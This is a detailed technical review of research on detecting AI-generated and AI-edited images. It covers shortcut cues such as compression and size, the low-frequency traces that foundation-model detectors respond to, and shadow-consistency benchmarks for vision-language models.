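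Training on the benchmark helped the detectors, and the three best then separated fully replaced backgrounds from their processed controls with AUCs above 0.95. They may still have relied partly on denoising traces that the controls lacked. Small edits remained harder to detect, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.81. Uluirmak and Kurban raised one detector, Mesorch, from an AUC of 0.777 to 0.860 on these edits by also training it to score each edited picture above its control.

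Tools that outline the edited area depend on processing in the opposite way. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested such tools on pictures with the original background restored around the edit and on pictures that the generator had redrawn completely. CAT-Net, the best of them, had an average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly marked pixels, of 0.89 on the first kind and 0.02 on the second. It works when the patch and its surroundings have different processing traces, and fails when the decoder has left the same traces across the whole picture.

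### What people notice

Nebioglu and colleagues also asked 153 people from ten countries to judge 20 images each as real or AI-edited. Participants recognized 63.8% of the standard edits and 56.2% of the exchanged ones. They labeled only 28.4% of real photographs as edited, so they could still tell exchanged edits from real photographs to some extent, although Nebioglu and colleagues describe the 56.2% figure as close to guessing.

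The decline came mostly from images with faces. Recognition fell from 70.6% to 55.1% for portraits edited somewhere other than the face, but only from 57.9% to 57.3% for indoor scenes without faces. The decoder had distorted facial details outside the marked area, and restoring the original pixels removed those distortions, which suggests that people, too, had partly been noticing the processing.

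### File formats and other accidental clues

Giving all three versions the same JPEG settings prevented detectors from using compression differences as a shortcut, a problem in many detector benchmarks. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined GenImage, a large collection in which the real photographs are JPEGs and the generated pictures are uncompressed PNGs. Detectors trained on it missed more generated pictures after compression. This result alone is weak evidence that they relied on compression differences, because compression may also destroy traces of generation.

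Real photographs contain no generation traces for compression to destroy, so the researchers compressed some that had been stored losslessly. One detector correctly labeled 80.5% of them before compression, 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. It had learned to treat JPEG artifacts as evidence that an image was real.

Image size was another clue. For example, a detector trained on generated pictures 128 pixels wide did worst on real photographs of about that size. Grommelt and colleagues then matched compression and size between the real and generated images. This left less than a quarter of the training images, yet a standard network's average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%.

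Detectors can still respond to processing rather than to generated content. *BIAS-ID* (2026) measures how compression, enlargement and rotation shift detectors' scores, and concludes that a biased detector's label can depend mainly on the compression level. An experiment designed to control for processing can introduce the same problem. In the first release of their benchmark, Uluirmak and Kurban saved untouched photographs in a lossless format and all the processed controls as JPEGs. A simple classifier that received only file properties, such as format and size, flagged 30% of the untouched photographs and 100% of the controls. Much of the apparent response to processing came from this difference in file format, which they removed in the next release.

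### Training without the accidental clues

One remedy is to make the generated training images from the real ones, so that both classes show the same scenes. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* did this in 2024 by pairing each photograph with a copy that an autoencoder had encoded and decoded. It also trained a detector on textures drawn by graphics software, which contain no scene with objects and cast shadows, so a detector can't learn from them whether a shadow is consistent. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the photograph experiment and found that training on one autoencoder's output worked for generators that used that autoencoder but transferred poorly to others.

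Guillaro and colleagues built B-Free's training set from 51,517 photographs, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make six generated versions of each. Some versions reproduce the whole scene through the full diffusion process, and others replace an object, with or without restoring the original background. In their tests, pairing photographs with pictures generated from matching text gave a mean balanced accuracy of 61.9%, compared with 80.7% for round trips and 96.4% for the full B-Free method.

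DDA instead tries to make the two classes differ as little as possible. Chen and colleagues pass a photograph through an autoencoder, replace the finest detail with that of the original, and blend the result with the original:

x_mix = r · x_real + (1 − r) · x_syn,

where r is a random blending weight. The blended picture counts as generated in training. Format, size and subject no longer distinguish the classes, so the detector has to learn the decoder's remaining traces. Chen and colleagues intend this, because they expect such traces to be common to many generators. DDA's fall from 0.976 to 0.584 on exchanged pictures is therefore what its training would lead one to expect. Removing accidental clues made it a better detector of decoder processing, which is useful for fully generated pictures but not for a small edit in an otherwise original photograph.

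Nebioglu and colleagues tried retraining on exchanged pictures. A CLIP-based network trained on standard edits had an accuracy of 0.984 on new standard edits but 0.598 on exchanged pictures. Training on exchanged pictures raised accuracy on them to 0.753 but lowered accuracy on standard edits to 0.688. Part of the gain probably came from a better-placed threshold, because the first network already ranked exchanged pictures above real ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.825, and retraining raised this only to 0.890.

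Training on equal numbers of standard and exchanged edits was a compromise. EfficientNet, another standard network, trained this way scored 0.888 on standard edits and 0.681 on exchanged ones, but only 0.578 on exchanged edits from FLUX.1, which was absent from its training. Retraining B-Free on exchanged pictures raised its detection rate for edits covering up to a fifth of the picture from 0.56 to 0.65. Retraining it on standard edits cut its overall accuracy on exchanged pictures from 0.811 to 0.628.

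Nebioglu and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap calls for a different architecture, because ten times as much data added only 7.5 percentage points. Their evidence is limited, since all the retraining used edits from the same three inpainters. Existing networks might learn more about the patches from a wider range of generators than from more examples from those three.

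## What do detectors built on foundation models respond to?

Encoding and decoding real photographs with an autoencoder made Corvi2023 label most of them AI-generated, but it has little effect on frozen-feature detectors. Cozzolino and colleagues trained a linear classifier on DINOv3's features, and the share of real photographs it labeled fake rose only from 2.1% to 4.5% after they passed through Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou and colleagues tested a similar detector on photographs that had passed through one of three autoencoders, and it flagged between 0.4% and 7.9% of them.

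A detector's training matters as well as its foundation model. DDA builds on DINOv2 but was trained on round-tripped photographs, and it flagged 68% to 99.7% of the same pictures. Nebioglu and colleagues also found that C2P-CLIP, which builds on CLIP, lost accuracy when they restored the original background around an edit.

A detector that ignores the decoder's trace but catches most generated pictures must respond to something else. Cozzolino and colleagues attribute its success to coarse statistical marks left by denoising. Willi and colleagues, who studied CLIP, found that high scores correlate with a clean, polished look. Zhou and colleagues attribute the detection ability to generated images in the foundation models' training data. All three explanations could be true, but only Cozzolino and colleagues changed images while keeping the scene nearly the same, so they have the best evidence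 about what causes the scores.

### Performance on unfamiliar generators

Cozzolino and colleagues trained their detectors on 162,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and an equal number of photographs, then tested them on images from ten generators. The table gives AUCs for detectors built on three foundation models. OpenCLIP and the newer MetaCLIP 2 both learned from captioned images. The third model is the largest version of DINOv3, which has about seven billion parameters.

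| Generator | OpenCLIP | MetaCLIP 2 | DINOv3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (used in training) | 0.896 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.762 | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.727 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.879 | 0.936 | 0.962 |
| FLUX | 0.847 | 0.967 | 0.996 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.950 | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Firefly | 0.895 | 0.929 | 0.922 |
| Midjourney | 0.777 | 0.965 | 0.997 |
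| Scale-RAE | 0.916 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| PixelDiT | 0.836 | 0.968 | 1.000 |
| **Mean** | **0.849** | **0.969** | **0.988** |

The DINOv3 detector separated PixelDiT's images from photographs almost perfectly, even though PixelDiT has no autoencoder and its images therefore can't contain a decoder's trace. PixelDiT and Scale-RAE also came out after DINOv3, so their images can't have been in its pretraining data.

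The test may have been fairly easy, though. All its photographs came from RAISE, a collection that Willi and colleagues criticize for its lack of variety. They found that it contains mostly outdoor and street scenes and that many pictures are too bright. Some of the separation between photographs and generated images could come from differences in subject and brightness.

### Regenerating a photograph

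To avoid comparing different collections, Cozzolino and colleagues made generated copies of 1,000 real photographs. They used DDIM, a way of running a diffusion model in which the only random ingredient is the starting noise. Each step takes a noisy code z_t and computes a less noisy one, z_τ:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − √β_t · ε̂) / √(1 − β_t)

z_τ = √(1 − β_τ) · ẑ₀ + √β_τ · ε̂.

Here β sets the noise level at a step, ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise, and ẑ₀ is the resulting estimate of the clean code. The second line adds back a smaller amount of the same noise. Because the steps are deterministic, the software can also run them in reverse, from a clean code toward noise, by choosing a τ noisier than t. This is called DDIM inversion, which is approximate.

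The experiment then went as follows:

1. Encode the photograph.
2. Run the inversion to a chosen depth k, between 0 (the original code) and T (almost pure noise).
3. Run the model back to zero noise, using the photograph's caption as the prompt.
4. Decode the result and give it to the detector.

At k = 0, this is just an autoencoder round trip, so any further change in the score at larger k must come from the diffusion steps.

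Up to about half the maximum depth, the copies stayed very close to the originals as measured by PSNR, which compares pixels, and LPIPS, which uses a neural network to approximate how different two pictures look to people. But the detector's average score rose steeply over this range, passing 0.5 at shallow depths. This happened with both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1.

A copy that looks almost the same as the photograph has its shadows in almost the same places and its parallel lines converging at almost the same points, so a new physical error is unlikely to explain the rise. One sentence in the paper's discussion attributes the scores to "high-level scene inconsistencies", but the experiment is evidence against this, because the scene hardly changed.

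PSNR and LPIPS don't test geometry, however, and regeneration may have shifted the shading slightly. Running the shadow and vanishing-point tests on the copies would show whether regeneration preserved the geometry. The experiment shows only that the detector can give a high score without a wrong shadow, not whether a wrong shadow would raise the score further.

### Which part of the copy raises the score?

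Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes of brightness and color across large areas, while high frequencies make up edges, grain and other fine detail. Cozzolino and colleagues built hybrids from each photograph and its copy at depth 0.4T, using the low frequencies of one and the high frequencies of the other. The hybrids looked coherent because the two pictures were nearly identical.

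The low frequencies largely determined the label. Replacing only the copy's frequencies from 0 to 0.05 with the photograph's shifted the detector's decision from fake to real. In the reverse hybrid, which combined the copy's low frequencies with the photograph's fine detail, the score rose as the copy's share grew, then leveled off at a cutoff of about 0.25. Detectors built on DINOv3 and MetaCLIP 2 both behaved this way. If the frequencies are in cycles per pixel, the usual unit, patterns below 0.05 take at least 20 pixels to repeat, so they are far coarser than sensor noise.

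This part of the experiment included only photographs whose copies the detector had labeled fake, which were more than half of the total. The results therefore describe how the detector caught those copies, but not why it missed the others.

The copies also varied less than the originals in the latent code. Cozzolino and colleagues measured this with the effective dimensionality,

ED = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ),

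where pⱼ is the share of the total variance along direction j. Four directions with equal shares give an ED of 4. If one direction has 70% of the variance and the others 10% each, ED is only about 2.6. It fell as the depth increased, reached its lowest point at about 0.75T and then partly recovered. This suggests that diffusion models reproduce only some of the variety in real images. Nobody has shown that the detectors respond to this loss, and Cozzolino and colleagues call the origin of the low-frequency traces an open problem.

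### Why "texture" is too crude a name

These traces are coarse, although "texture" usually suggests fine surface detail, such as skin or fabric. Low frequencies also carry a scene's layout and the broad pattern of light across it. A wall that gets brighter with distance from the only lamp would be a physical error at low frequencies, so finding the signal there doesn't rule out that detectors respond to physical errors.

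Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3*, argue for a more physical interpretation. They tested DINOv3 on altered images from ten commercial generators. Accuracy was up to 16.2 percentage points higher when they kept only the coarse structure than when they kept only fine detail. Replacing half of each image's patches with their average color lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while shuffling patches within small neighborhoods lowered it by 5.6. Removing fine detail and then shuffling all the patches reduced performance almost to chance. They conclude that DINOv3 relies on the overall organization of the scene. They suggest that it works on unfamiliar generators because errors in perspective, illumination and layout persist from one diffusion model to the next.

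Their results do show that spatial arrangement matters, but shuffling is a poor test of perspective or illumination. It breaks up shadows and converging lines, along with every smooth variation in brightness, and it creates new edges between patches. The regeneration experiment separates these possibilities better, since it leaves the layout almost intact and the score still rises. Another of Huang and colleagues' results also fits badly with a physical explanation. DINOv3 produces one set of features that summarizes the whole picture, and detection based on this summary alone became 2.4 points more accurate after shuffling. (Detection based on the features of individual patches became 6.2 points less accurate.)

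Zhou and colleagues' results are ambiguous in the same way. They used a benchmark called AIGI-Now, which includes pictures degraded so heavily that fine traces should be gone. On those pictures, their DINOv3 detector averaged about 89% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for NPR. They interpret the remaining signal as semantic, meaning it concerns what the picture shows. But coarse traces can also survive degradation, so the result doesn't show whether the detector responds to strange scenes or to unusual low-frequency statistics in ordinary ones.

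None of these studies appears to have moved a shadow or a vanishing point and measured the effect on a detector's score. In the closest test, Esfahani and colleagues used CLIP to match rendered scenes with eleven descriptions, ten of physical errors and one of a correct scene. CLIP chose the right description 6.2% of the time, below the 9.1% expected from guessing, and missed 90% of the scenes with errors. This suggests that CLIP doesn't readily connect such errors with words, but a classifier trained on its image features might still detect them.

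### Clean, polished pictures

Willi and colleagues tried to describe in words what a CLIP-based detector's scores correlate with. They made 168 scales, mostly about photographic qualities, from pairs of opposite phrases such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail". CLIP encodes images and phrases in the same space, so subtracting one phrase's encoding from the other's gives a direction v, and an image's position on the scale is e · v, where e is the image's encoding.

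For each scale, they computed the correlation with the detector's score separately for photographs and generated images, then averaged the two correlations. If they had combined the two groups, any quality that differs between them would have correlated with the score, because the detector is usually right.

The images came from SynthCLIC, a collection the researchers built by captioning photographs and giving the captions to recent generators. Images with higher "generated" scores tended to have clean framing (a correlation of 0.33), clean rendering in low light (0.31) and high clarity (0.26). Lower scores went with the texture of instant film (0.30), a documentary look (0.22) and legible text (0.20). These correlations are weak, and even the strongest, clean framing, accounts for only about 11% of the variation in scores.

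A classifier that received only the 168 scale values had an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.921 for the full detector. The named qualities therefore contain much of the information needed to detect generated images. But the detector may not use that information, and Willi and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish causal use.

Suppose denoising leaves a coarse trace that raises the detector's score and also smooths the dark parts of a picture. Clean low-light rendering would then correlate with the score even if it had no effect on the score itself. The scales may also be mislabeled, since a direction called "instant-film texture" might really measure faded colors. Testing whether a quality affects the score requires changing it in a photograph, for example by adding film grain, and measuring the score again. If polish raises the score, the detector may be prone to false alarms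 on professional photographs.

Another result from Willi and colleagues, reported as mean average precision (mAP), makes the polish explanation more plausible. To calculate average precision, images are first sorted by score. Each generated image is then assigned the share of images down to that point in the list that are generated, and average precision is the average of these shares. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives about 0.5 when the classes are the same size. mAP is the mean of the average precisions for the different generators.

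| Training images | Test images | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot, mostly from older generators called GANs | CNNSpot | 0.96 |
| SynthCLIC, from recent diffusion models | SynthCLIC | 0.92 |
| SynthCLIC | CNNSpot | 0.42 |

The last figure is below chance, and the AUC in this test was 0.094, which means the detector gave the photograph a higher "generated" score than the GAN image in about nine out of ten pairs. If the GAN images had only lacked the traces that the detector had learned, its ranking should have been close to random. For the ranking to reverse, some feature the detector relied on must have differed between photographs and generated images in the opposite direction from its training data. The GAN images that a detector trained on CNNSpot scored as most clearly generated had low resolution and visible defects, whereas SynthCLIC's generated images look cleaner than photographs. A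 detector that associates a clean look with generation would make this mistake, although differences between the two sets of photographs may also have contributed.

So CLIP's frozen features don't guarantee good performance on new generators. On another benchmark, the detector trained on SynthCLIC had an average precision of 0.87 for latent diffusion models but 0.41 for the only pixel-based diffusion model. The DINOv3 detector performed well on that kind of generator.

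Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NS-Net*, provide evidence that information about a picture's subject doesn't help to detect generated images. They compared CLIP's features for 1,000 photographs and 1,000 generated images. On a plot, the two groups formed separate clusters when their subjects were unrelated, but overlapped when the images were generated from captions of the photographs. Removing the part of the image features that lines up with the caption separated the groups again. It also cut CLIP's accuracy at naming objects from 72.0% to 15.4%, which confirms that much of the information about subjects was gone. This is compatible with the findings on polish, because a caption mostly names the subject and may leave out how clean the picture looks. However, the evidence for the separation is a plot judged by eye, so it doesn't show how much of the detection signal remained.

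### Did pretraining teach the models to recognize generated images?

Zhou and colleagues' DINOv3 detector had a balanced accuracy of 91.4% on Chameleon, 96.1% on WildRF, 94.3% on SocialRF and 94.8% on CommunityAI, all sets of pictures from the open internet. The same kind of classifier on DINOv2 averaged 63.6%. They suspect the training data explains the difference, because the number of pages from AI image sites in a large public archive of the web began to grow rapidly in 2023.

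One test compared two DINOv3 models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. The detector built on the model pretrained on web images caught 89.5% of Chameleon's generated pictures, while the detector built on the model pretrained on satellite images caught 12.1%. Both detectors labeled more than 93% of the real photographs correctly.

Zhou and colleagues write that this "proves" the satellite model failed because it had never seen generated images. But the model may have had poor features for everyday pictures, since satellite images contain no faces, rooms or street-level views, and there were fewer of them (493 million against about 1.7 billion). A better comparison would use the same web images with the generated ones removed. They acknowledge elsewhere that a fully controlled study was beyond the paper's scope.

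Zhou and colleagues used models trained with captions to compare generated pictures with a list of words and phrases. For the generated pictures in the Chameleon dataset, the closest match was "modern design" with the original CLIP from 2021 and "AI generated" with the 2025 model Perception Encoder (PE). For 3,000 pictures from a Midjourney forum, PE's closest match was "midjourney_images".

Cai and colleagues used this association to initialize a classifier with the encodings of "AI generated" and "a real photo". For PE, this raised accuracy on internet images from 84.8% to 92.9%. When they swapped the two phrases and kept the training the same, accuracy fell to 38.7%. The phrases alone, with no detector training, reached 86.5%. Of the five models compared, only the three that already matched generated pictures with "AI generated" improved. OpenCLIP, one of the other two, got worse.

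These experiments make it likely that some models learned during pretraining what images captioned "AI generated" have in common, but they don't identify the shared property. Either a coarse trace or an impossible shadow could bring an image closer to the phrase "AI generated", so calling the association semantic doesn't show which kind of evidence the models use.

Zhou and colleagues also found that fine-tuning, which adjusts the foundation model itself, lowered the DINOv3 detector's accuracy on Chameleon from 91.4% to as little as 71.8%. Cozzolino and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning raised the mean AUC from 0.988 to 0.995. The two studies used different test images and different training data. Cozzolino and colleagues trained on the version of GenImage that Grommelt and colleagues had corrected for differences in compression and size. Zhou and colleagues mention no such correction,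 so fine-tuning may have given their model more opportunity to learn those differences.

The DINOv3 detector had other weaknesses besides barely detecting round trips. Its accuracy on locally edited pictures was between 45% and 61%, depending on the editing method. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the way the detector combines features from the whole picture, which lets the untouched area outweigh the edit. It detected 93.0% of generated images, but only 64.7% when someone had photographed or scanned them from a screen or print, and 71.2% after they had passed through social media. NPR detected 0.2% in the social media test, so DINOv3 still provides a much more durable signal.

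### Is reliance on traces a fault?

Relying on traces is easy to defend if the task is to determine an image's origin, because the generator causes the traces whatever the image depicts. The evidence is also strong in practice. On Chameleon, the DINOv3 detector flags 89.5% of generated images and 6.7% of photographs, so a "generated" label multiplies the odds that an image is generated by about 13, and a "real" label divides them by about 9.

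*When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) argues that detectors built on foundation models rely on a picture's subject when forensic traces are weak. The subject is poor evidence of origin because generators can make pictures of anything. The paper reports that reducing the subject's influence improved detection on unfamiliar data.

This defense applies to the label, but it doesn't make a written explanation about shadows true. The linear detectors in these studies produce no explanations, so the problem arises only in systems that add text, such as AIGI-Holmes.

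A trace may also disappear when the generation process changes. Removing the autoencoder did not help PixelDiT's images escape detection, but until someone identifies which part of the diffusion process leaves the low-frequency traces, nobody can predict which change would remove them. A developer might defeat the detector by training a generator to match the coarse statistics of photographs more closely, even if its shadows remained wrong. A generator could also learn to render shadows correctly and still be easy to detect.

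Some users, such as newsrooms, want to know whether a picture shows what happened rather than where its pixels came from, and a trace-based detector could mislead them. If someone sharpened a genuine news photograph by running it through a diffusion model at low depth, the detector could label the result AI-generated even though the event took place as shown. It could also pass a photograph in which a generator had added one person to a crowd.

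## Can vision-language models recognize a physical error when little else gives it away?

A model can't reliably base a verdict on a wrong shadow unless it can tell a wrong shadow from a correct one. This ability is therefore worth testing in vision-language models, the detectors that write about shadows. As in the crossed test, the images should differ as little as possible apart from the physical error.

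Two benchmarks published in October 2026 come close to this ideal. Morita, Kitada and colleagues built ShadowBench, the benchmark in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, from real photographs. Esfahani and colleagues rendered their scenes with graphics software. The models tested judged shadow direction badly on both benchmarks, but they are all older than today's leading models.

### How ShadowBench makes a wrong shadow

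ShadowBench starts from two photographs of the same place, one taken before and one after someone put an object there. The ground in the object's shadow is darker in the later photograph, so the researchers can compute the shadow's opacity at each pixel:

α = 1 − (brightness with the object / brightness without it),

with negative values set to zero. If a patch of pavement has a brightness of 200 without the object and 120 with it, α is 0.4. This turns the shadow into a separate layer, which the software can put back anywhere by multiplying the background by 1 − α.

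The researchers made three versions of each scene: the object with its own shadow, the object with no shadow, and the object and its shadow mirrored left to right on the unchanged background. If mirroring left an object floating or stuck in a wall, an annotator moved it to the nearest plausible spot. After an automatic check and a review by three annotators, 458 of the original 2,715 scenes remained.

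Models then do three tasks:

- **Reading:** The model sees the correct shadow and names the direction in which it falls.
- **Inferring:** The model sees the version without a shadow and names the direction in which the shadow would fall.
- **Validating:** The model judges whether a shadow is physically consistent with the scene.

Reading only requires finding the dark shape next to the object, while inferring and validating require evidence from elsewhere in the picture, such as other shadows, the sky or the shading on nearby surfaces.

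The researchers tested 19 open models and, in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, two directions | 50.0 | 88.1 | 92.4 | 97.6 |
| Reading, three directions | 33.3 | 81.7 | 88.6 | 93.2 |
| Reading, five directions | 20.0 | 52.2 | 74.8 | 84.7 |
| Inferring, three directions | 33.3 | 46.4 | 50.8 | 85.7 |
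| Validating, one picture | 50.0 | 52.7 | 52.4 | 92.6 |
| Validating, pair of pictures | 50.0 | 54.1 | 63.0 | 90.9 |

The human figures come from three master's students who each judged 80 scenes per task, so they are rough, but the gaps in the last three rows are far too large for this to matter.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the same three-way question fell 38 points when the shadow was removed. Without the shadow, many open models gave almost the same answer to every scene. Gemma-4-26B, for example, answered "right" for 84% of the scenes. It was correct for 93% of the shadows that fell to the right, 28% of those that fell downward in the picture and 10% of those that fell to the left, an average of about 44%.

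Models were imprecise even at reading the direction of a visible shadow. In a preliminary test that asked for the direction as an hour on a clock face, the best model gave the exact hour 31% of the time and came within one hour 44% of the time, compared with 8% and 25% for guessing. The forensic calculations need lines accurate to a few degrees, so a model this imprecise could not do them by eye.

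### Removing the bias toward "yes"

The single-picture question has a weakness, which is that a model may have a favorite answer. GPT-5 called 92% of the shadows consistent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro called 77% of them inconsistent. Because exactly half of the shadows were wrong, these figures determine how much a complaint from each model is worth. Let w be the share of wrong shadows that Gemini 3.1 Pro called inconsistent, and c the share of correct ones. Then

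(w + c)/2 = 0.77 and (w + 1 − c)/2 = 0.524,

where 0.524 is its balanced accuracy. The solution is w ≈ 0.79 and c ≈ 0.75. A complaint from Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore multiplied the odds that the shadow was wrong by only 0.79/0.75, or about 1.06. For GPT-5, w was about 0.11 and c about 0.05. Its complaints doubled the odds, but it accepted nine out of ten wrong shadows.

In the paired question, the researchers show the model the correct and mirrored versions side by side and ask which one is physically correct. A model can no longer answer "yes" to everything, but it might always pick the left picture. The researchers therefore show every pair twice, swapping the pictures the second time. A model that always picks the left is right once and wrong once for each pair, so it scores exactly 50%.

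Comparing answers across the two orders also shows how often a model chose by side and how often by picture. GPT-5 was right in both orders for 17.2% of the pairs. Its overall score of 54.1% implies that it was right once for 73.8% and never for 9.0%. When it was right once, it had picked the same side both times, and so a different picture each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right both times for 45.5% of the pairs, once for 35.0% and never for 19.5%.

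*Where Did the Light Come From?* slightly overstates its results when it concludes that every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro is at chance. When GPT-5 chose the same picture in both orders, it chose the correct one about twice as often as the mirrored one, which is unlikely to be luck over 458 pairs. The paper's text also says that every open model is within 3 points of 50%, but its table lists Gemma-4-12B at 56.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 55.2%. These models are probably sensitive to something in the pictures, but much too faintly to support a verdict about a particular photograph.

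### More than the shadow changes

Mirroring flips the object together with its shadow, so the two pictures in a pair also differ in which way the object faces and usually in where it stands. Any writing on the object is reversed too. A model could use any of these clues, so the 63.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't prove that it compared the shadow with the light.

The object's shading flips along with its shadow, so the two still agree and conflict only with the background. If the sun is on the left, for example, the mirrored object is bright on its right side and casts its shadow to the left. Some models might detect a conflict between an object's shading and its shadow but not a conflict with the rest of the scene, and this test would not measure that ability.

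The researchers rotated the shadow around the object's base and left the object's pixels unchanged. The open models picked the correct picture 64.0% of the time, up from 51.4% for mirrored pairs. But a rotated shadow often has a shape that the object could not cast under any light, and rotation can leave visible flaws. Accuracy fell to 57.1% on the 112 pairs in which both shadows were about equally visible and the rotated one looked clean. In another version, an image editor redrew each rotated shadow to give it a natural shape. Annotators found 98 of these 1,374 edits free of artifacts, and the models scored 52.3% on those.

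Accuracy fell toward chance as the other clues disappeared, which suggests that the models had been using those clues. People still judged the screened pairs correctly 94.4% of the time, which is evidence against the explanation that these pairs were simply harder.

The models did much better when the choice was between a correct shadow and no shadow. Open models averaged 79.9% on these pairs, and the best reached 93.3%. Part of this improvement may come from a tendency to pick the more complete picture. Still, the result makes a written claim that an object casts no shadow more credible than a claim that its shadow falls the wrong way.

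### Reasoning step by step, or drawing the shadow

A model might have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it when it answers immediately. The researchers therefore asked the 19 open models to reason step by step, and in a separate run also told them to consider neighboring shadows, the sky and the lighting. Each prompt raised average accuracy on inferring by 0.4 points. On the paired question, the first prompt lowered average accuracy by 1.0 points and the second by 0.4.

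Handing part of the task to an image generator helped much more. The procedure for the inferring task was:

1. The vision-language model writes a request to add a shadow to the object, without stating a direction.
2. FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor, draws the shadow.
3. The vision-language model reads the direction of the shadow in the new picture.

Average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 58.9%, and all 19 models improved. To find out where the gain came from, the researchers replaced the editor's shadow with one pointing in a random direction for ten of the models. Accuracy fell to 30.7%, about chance. It was 67.9% with a shadow in the true direction and 65.0% with the editor's own shadow. The editor therefore supplied nearly all of the useful information. This also shows that the photographs contained enough evidence about the light, which the vision-language models had failed to use.

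The same procedure raised the average on the paired question from 51.4% to 73.5%, with the model now choosing the picture that matched the editor's drawing. This gain is harder to interpret. If the editor worked from the version without a shadow, as it did for inferring, its drawing showed the object in the same place and facing the same way as in the correct picture, so a model could have found the match by comparing the objects and ignoring the shadows.

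Morita and colleagues conclude that the vision-language models lack knowledge about light rather than reasoning ability. Their results support this for the open models, but they did not report results for step-by-step prompting of GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Prompting an open model to write out its steps may also help less than the long reasoning that newer models learn in training.

### The same error made in a different way

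Esfahani and colleagues took a different approach and trained models to recognize physical errors, then tested whether the skill carried over to errors made by another method. They used a renderer, Mitsuba 3, to make 500 simple rooms containing objects such as spheres and boxes. Each room appears in one correct version and ten with a physical error, for 5,500 images in all. Four of the errors concern shadows:

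- The shadow falls in the wrong direction.
- The object has no cast shadow.
- The dark line where the object touches the floor is missing.
- The object's shading comes from one light and its shadow from another.

The other six concern reflections, highlights, floating objects and objects that wrongly cover one another.

The researchers mainly tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023. They left its image encoder, a version of CLIP, unchanged and fine-tuned part of its language model on 300 of the rooms. For each picture, the model had to decide whether there was an error, name the error, draw a box around the affected area and explain the problem.

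The model was tested on three sets of 50 unseen rooms. The standard set was generated in the same way as the training rooms. The "appearance shift" set introduced new object shapes, materials and lighting. The "intervention shift" set kept the familiar appearance but constructed the errors differently. For example, a wrong shadow can be made by moving the light in the renderer or by copying in a shadow from another rendering of the scene. The model was trained on errors made with only one of these methods and tested on errors made with the other.

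| Test set | Naming the error (macro-F1) | Detecting any error (macro-F1) | Overlap of the box with the true area | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.0 | 94.8 | 60.5 | 77.4% |
| New appearance | 52.4 | 86.7 | 50.6 | 68.3% |
| New construction method | 40.8 | 77.9 | 41.7 | 58.9% |
| People, standard set | 82.0 | 96.0 | 74.0 | 91.0% |

For each label, F1 combines recall (the share of pictures with that label that the model finds) and precision (the share of pictures the model gives that label that actually have it). Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all labels, here the ten errors and "correct". A model that gives every picture the same label would score 1.5 on naming.

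When a different method was used to produce the errors, the model's score for naming them fell by 23.2 points, twice the loss caused by new shapes and materials. A model that had learned to compare shadows with lamps should have lost little, because a shadow that contradicts the lamp does so whichever method produced it, and the rooms looked like those in training. The most likely explanation is that the model had partly learned the editing marks of the first method, which were absent or different in the new test.

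The drop could also mean that the new method produced subtler errors. The researchers tried to prevent this by matching the size of the affected areas and the strength of the changes, but they report human scores only for the standard set, so the two kinds of errors may not be equally visible to people. They also report both shifts only for LLaVA. Two newer open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, did slightly better on the standard set, at 67.8 and 66.0, but this doesn't show whether they relied less on editing marks. LLaVA's 40.8 is still far above 1.5, so part of what it learned carried over.

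On the standard set, LLaVA flagged 99.6% of the pictures that contained an error, but its accuracy figures imply that it named the wrong error or none in roughly 38% of those it flagged. The flagging rate alone therefore overstates how often the model recognized the violation.

In an earlier pilot with 1,650 pictures, the model found every missing cast shadow and 98% of the missing contact shadows. It found only 12% of the shadows in the wrong direction and none of those that conflicted with the object's shading. As in ShadowBench, the model was better at judging whether a shadow was present than whether its direction was right.

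The figures reported by Esfahani and colleagues are inconsistent with their explanation for the zero, which is that the model confused two similar labels and called these pictures "wrong shadow direction". That label had an F1 of 0.214 and a recall of 0.120, which is possible only if almost every use of it was correct, so the model can't have given it to many pictures from the other category. The low recall means that the model usually failed to identify what was wrong with the light, though it may have flagged the pictures as wrong under other labels.

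### From rendered rooms to edited photographs

Esfahani and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned LLaVA on *PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025), which measures whether image-editing models produce physically realistic results. Its 900 edits include removing an object, which should also remove the object's shadow and reflection. People marked the areas where the physical consequences should appear, and each edit has four or five yes-or-no questions about those areas. A vision-language model such as GPT-5 answers the questions, and the editing model's score is the share that match the reference answers.

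In this test, LLaVA answered the questions in place of the usual judge. After training only on the rendered rooms, it got 38.6% right. Training on another 20,000 examples of edited images raised this to 49.1%. The researchers describe a large gap in transfer, but both scores may be below chance, since guessing would score 50% if "yes" and "no" are equally common among the reference answers. Some of the failures were malformed answers, which made up 14.2% of the output before the extra training and 8.6% after it. The results show little sign that the skill learned in rendered rooms worked on edited photographs.

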